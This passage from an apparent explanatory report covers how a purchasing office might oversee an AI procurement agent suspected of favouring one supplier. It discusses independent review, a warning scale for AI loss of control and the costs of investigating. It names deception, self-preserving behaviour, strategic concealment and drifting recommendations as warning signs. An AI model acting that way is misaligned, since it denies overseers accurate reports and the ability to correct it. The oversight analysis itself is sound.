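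The part about cause fits much better. The hospital argued that the manager's own investigation should clear it. According to Proskauer's *The Take-Aways from the Supreme Court's Cat's Paw Decision*, the court refused to adopt this as a "hard-and-fast rule", though in some cases an independent investigation may show that the supervisor's bias did not cause the outcome. An official who says she checked the agent's recommendation is in the same position as that manager. If she checked it only against the agent's summary of the bids, her review was not independent.

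### Warning levels

A scale of warning levels can help an organisation decide how seriously to take an alarm. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed such a scale for AI systems that escape human control.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
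| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several deployments, or two signs in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections fail, and harm occurs at scale |

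The signs include deception, self-preserving behaviour and gradual drift. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on four closed-door meetings with experts, follow-up interviews and two simulated crises. They took no position on the current level but warned that the systems may already be in use at scale by level 4.

The scale is not much help to a single organisation. Most of its levels describe conditions across research laboratories and many deployments, so the purchasing office would be at the same level as every other office both before and after its supplier's share jumped. Users have already reported hundreds of incidents with AI products, which would probably put everyone at level 2 or above. The criteria also give odd results when applied to one office, because the purchasing office's badly worded instruction did measurable harm, a criterion for level 4, yet the office fixed it by deleting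 a sentence. The scale also lists no actions for each level, because the institute left concrete mitigation to later publications.

The office can still borrow the idea of agreeing on responses in advance. When one chart raises an alarm, the office could save the evidence and check the award records within a week. If it couldn't explain the alarm, it would restrict the agent and have a second team decide a sample of awards. If the sample showed that awards were moving away from what officials wanted, the office would stop using the agent's recommendations until it knew why.

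### Acting too early and waiting too long

Investigating a false alarm wastes staff time. At an assumed $60 an hour, having a second team decide 160 awards again costs about $29,000. If the alarm is real, and the supplier's 13 extra awards a month are worth $50,000 each and are 5% worse value than the alternatives, the office loses about $32,500 a month. If the office thinks there is only a 15% chance that the alarm is real, the expected loss is about $4,900 a month, and the second team's work would have to prevent about six months of losses to pay for itself. At a 50% chance, it would have to prevent less than two months of losses. The cheap checks are therefore worth doing first, since they may greatly raise or lower the estimated chance that the alarm is real.

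The office should be willing to copy logs on weak evidence, but it should require much stronger evidence before naming a culprit, because a false accusation is hard to undo. The office can restore the agent's permissions in an afternoon, but a supplier wrongly accused of cheating may lose other customers, and an employee may lose a job.

Waiting also has drawbacks, and they grow as people come to rely on the agent. A purchasing office could become as dependent on its agent as the invented defence ministry was on its logistics system. If comparing bids by hand takes three hours per award, 200 awards a month take 600 hours, which four officials working 160 hours each can just manage. If they fall out of practice and each comparison takes five hours, they would need 1,000 hours and could no longer do without the agent. They could still take it off a randomly chosen quarter of the tenders, which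 would require 250 hours of their time a month.
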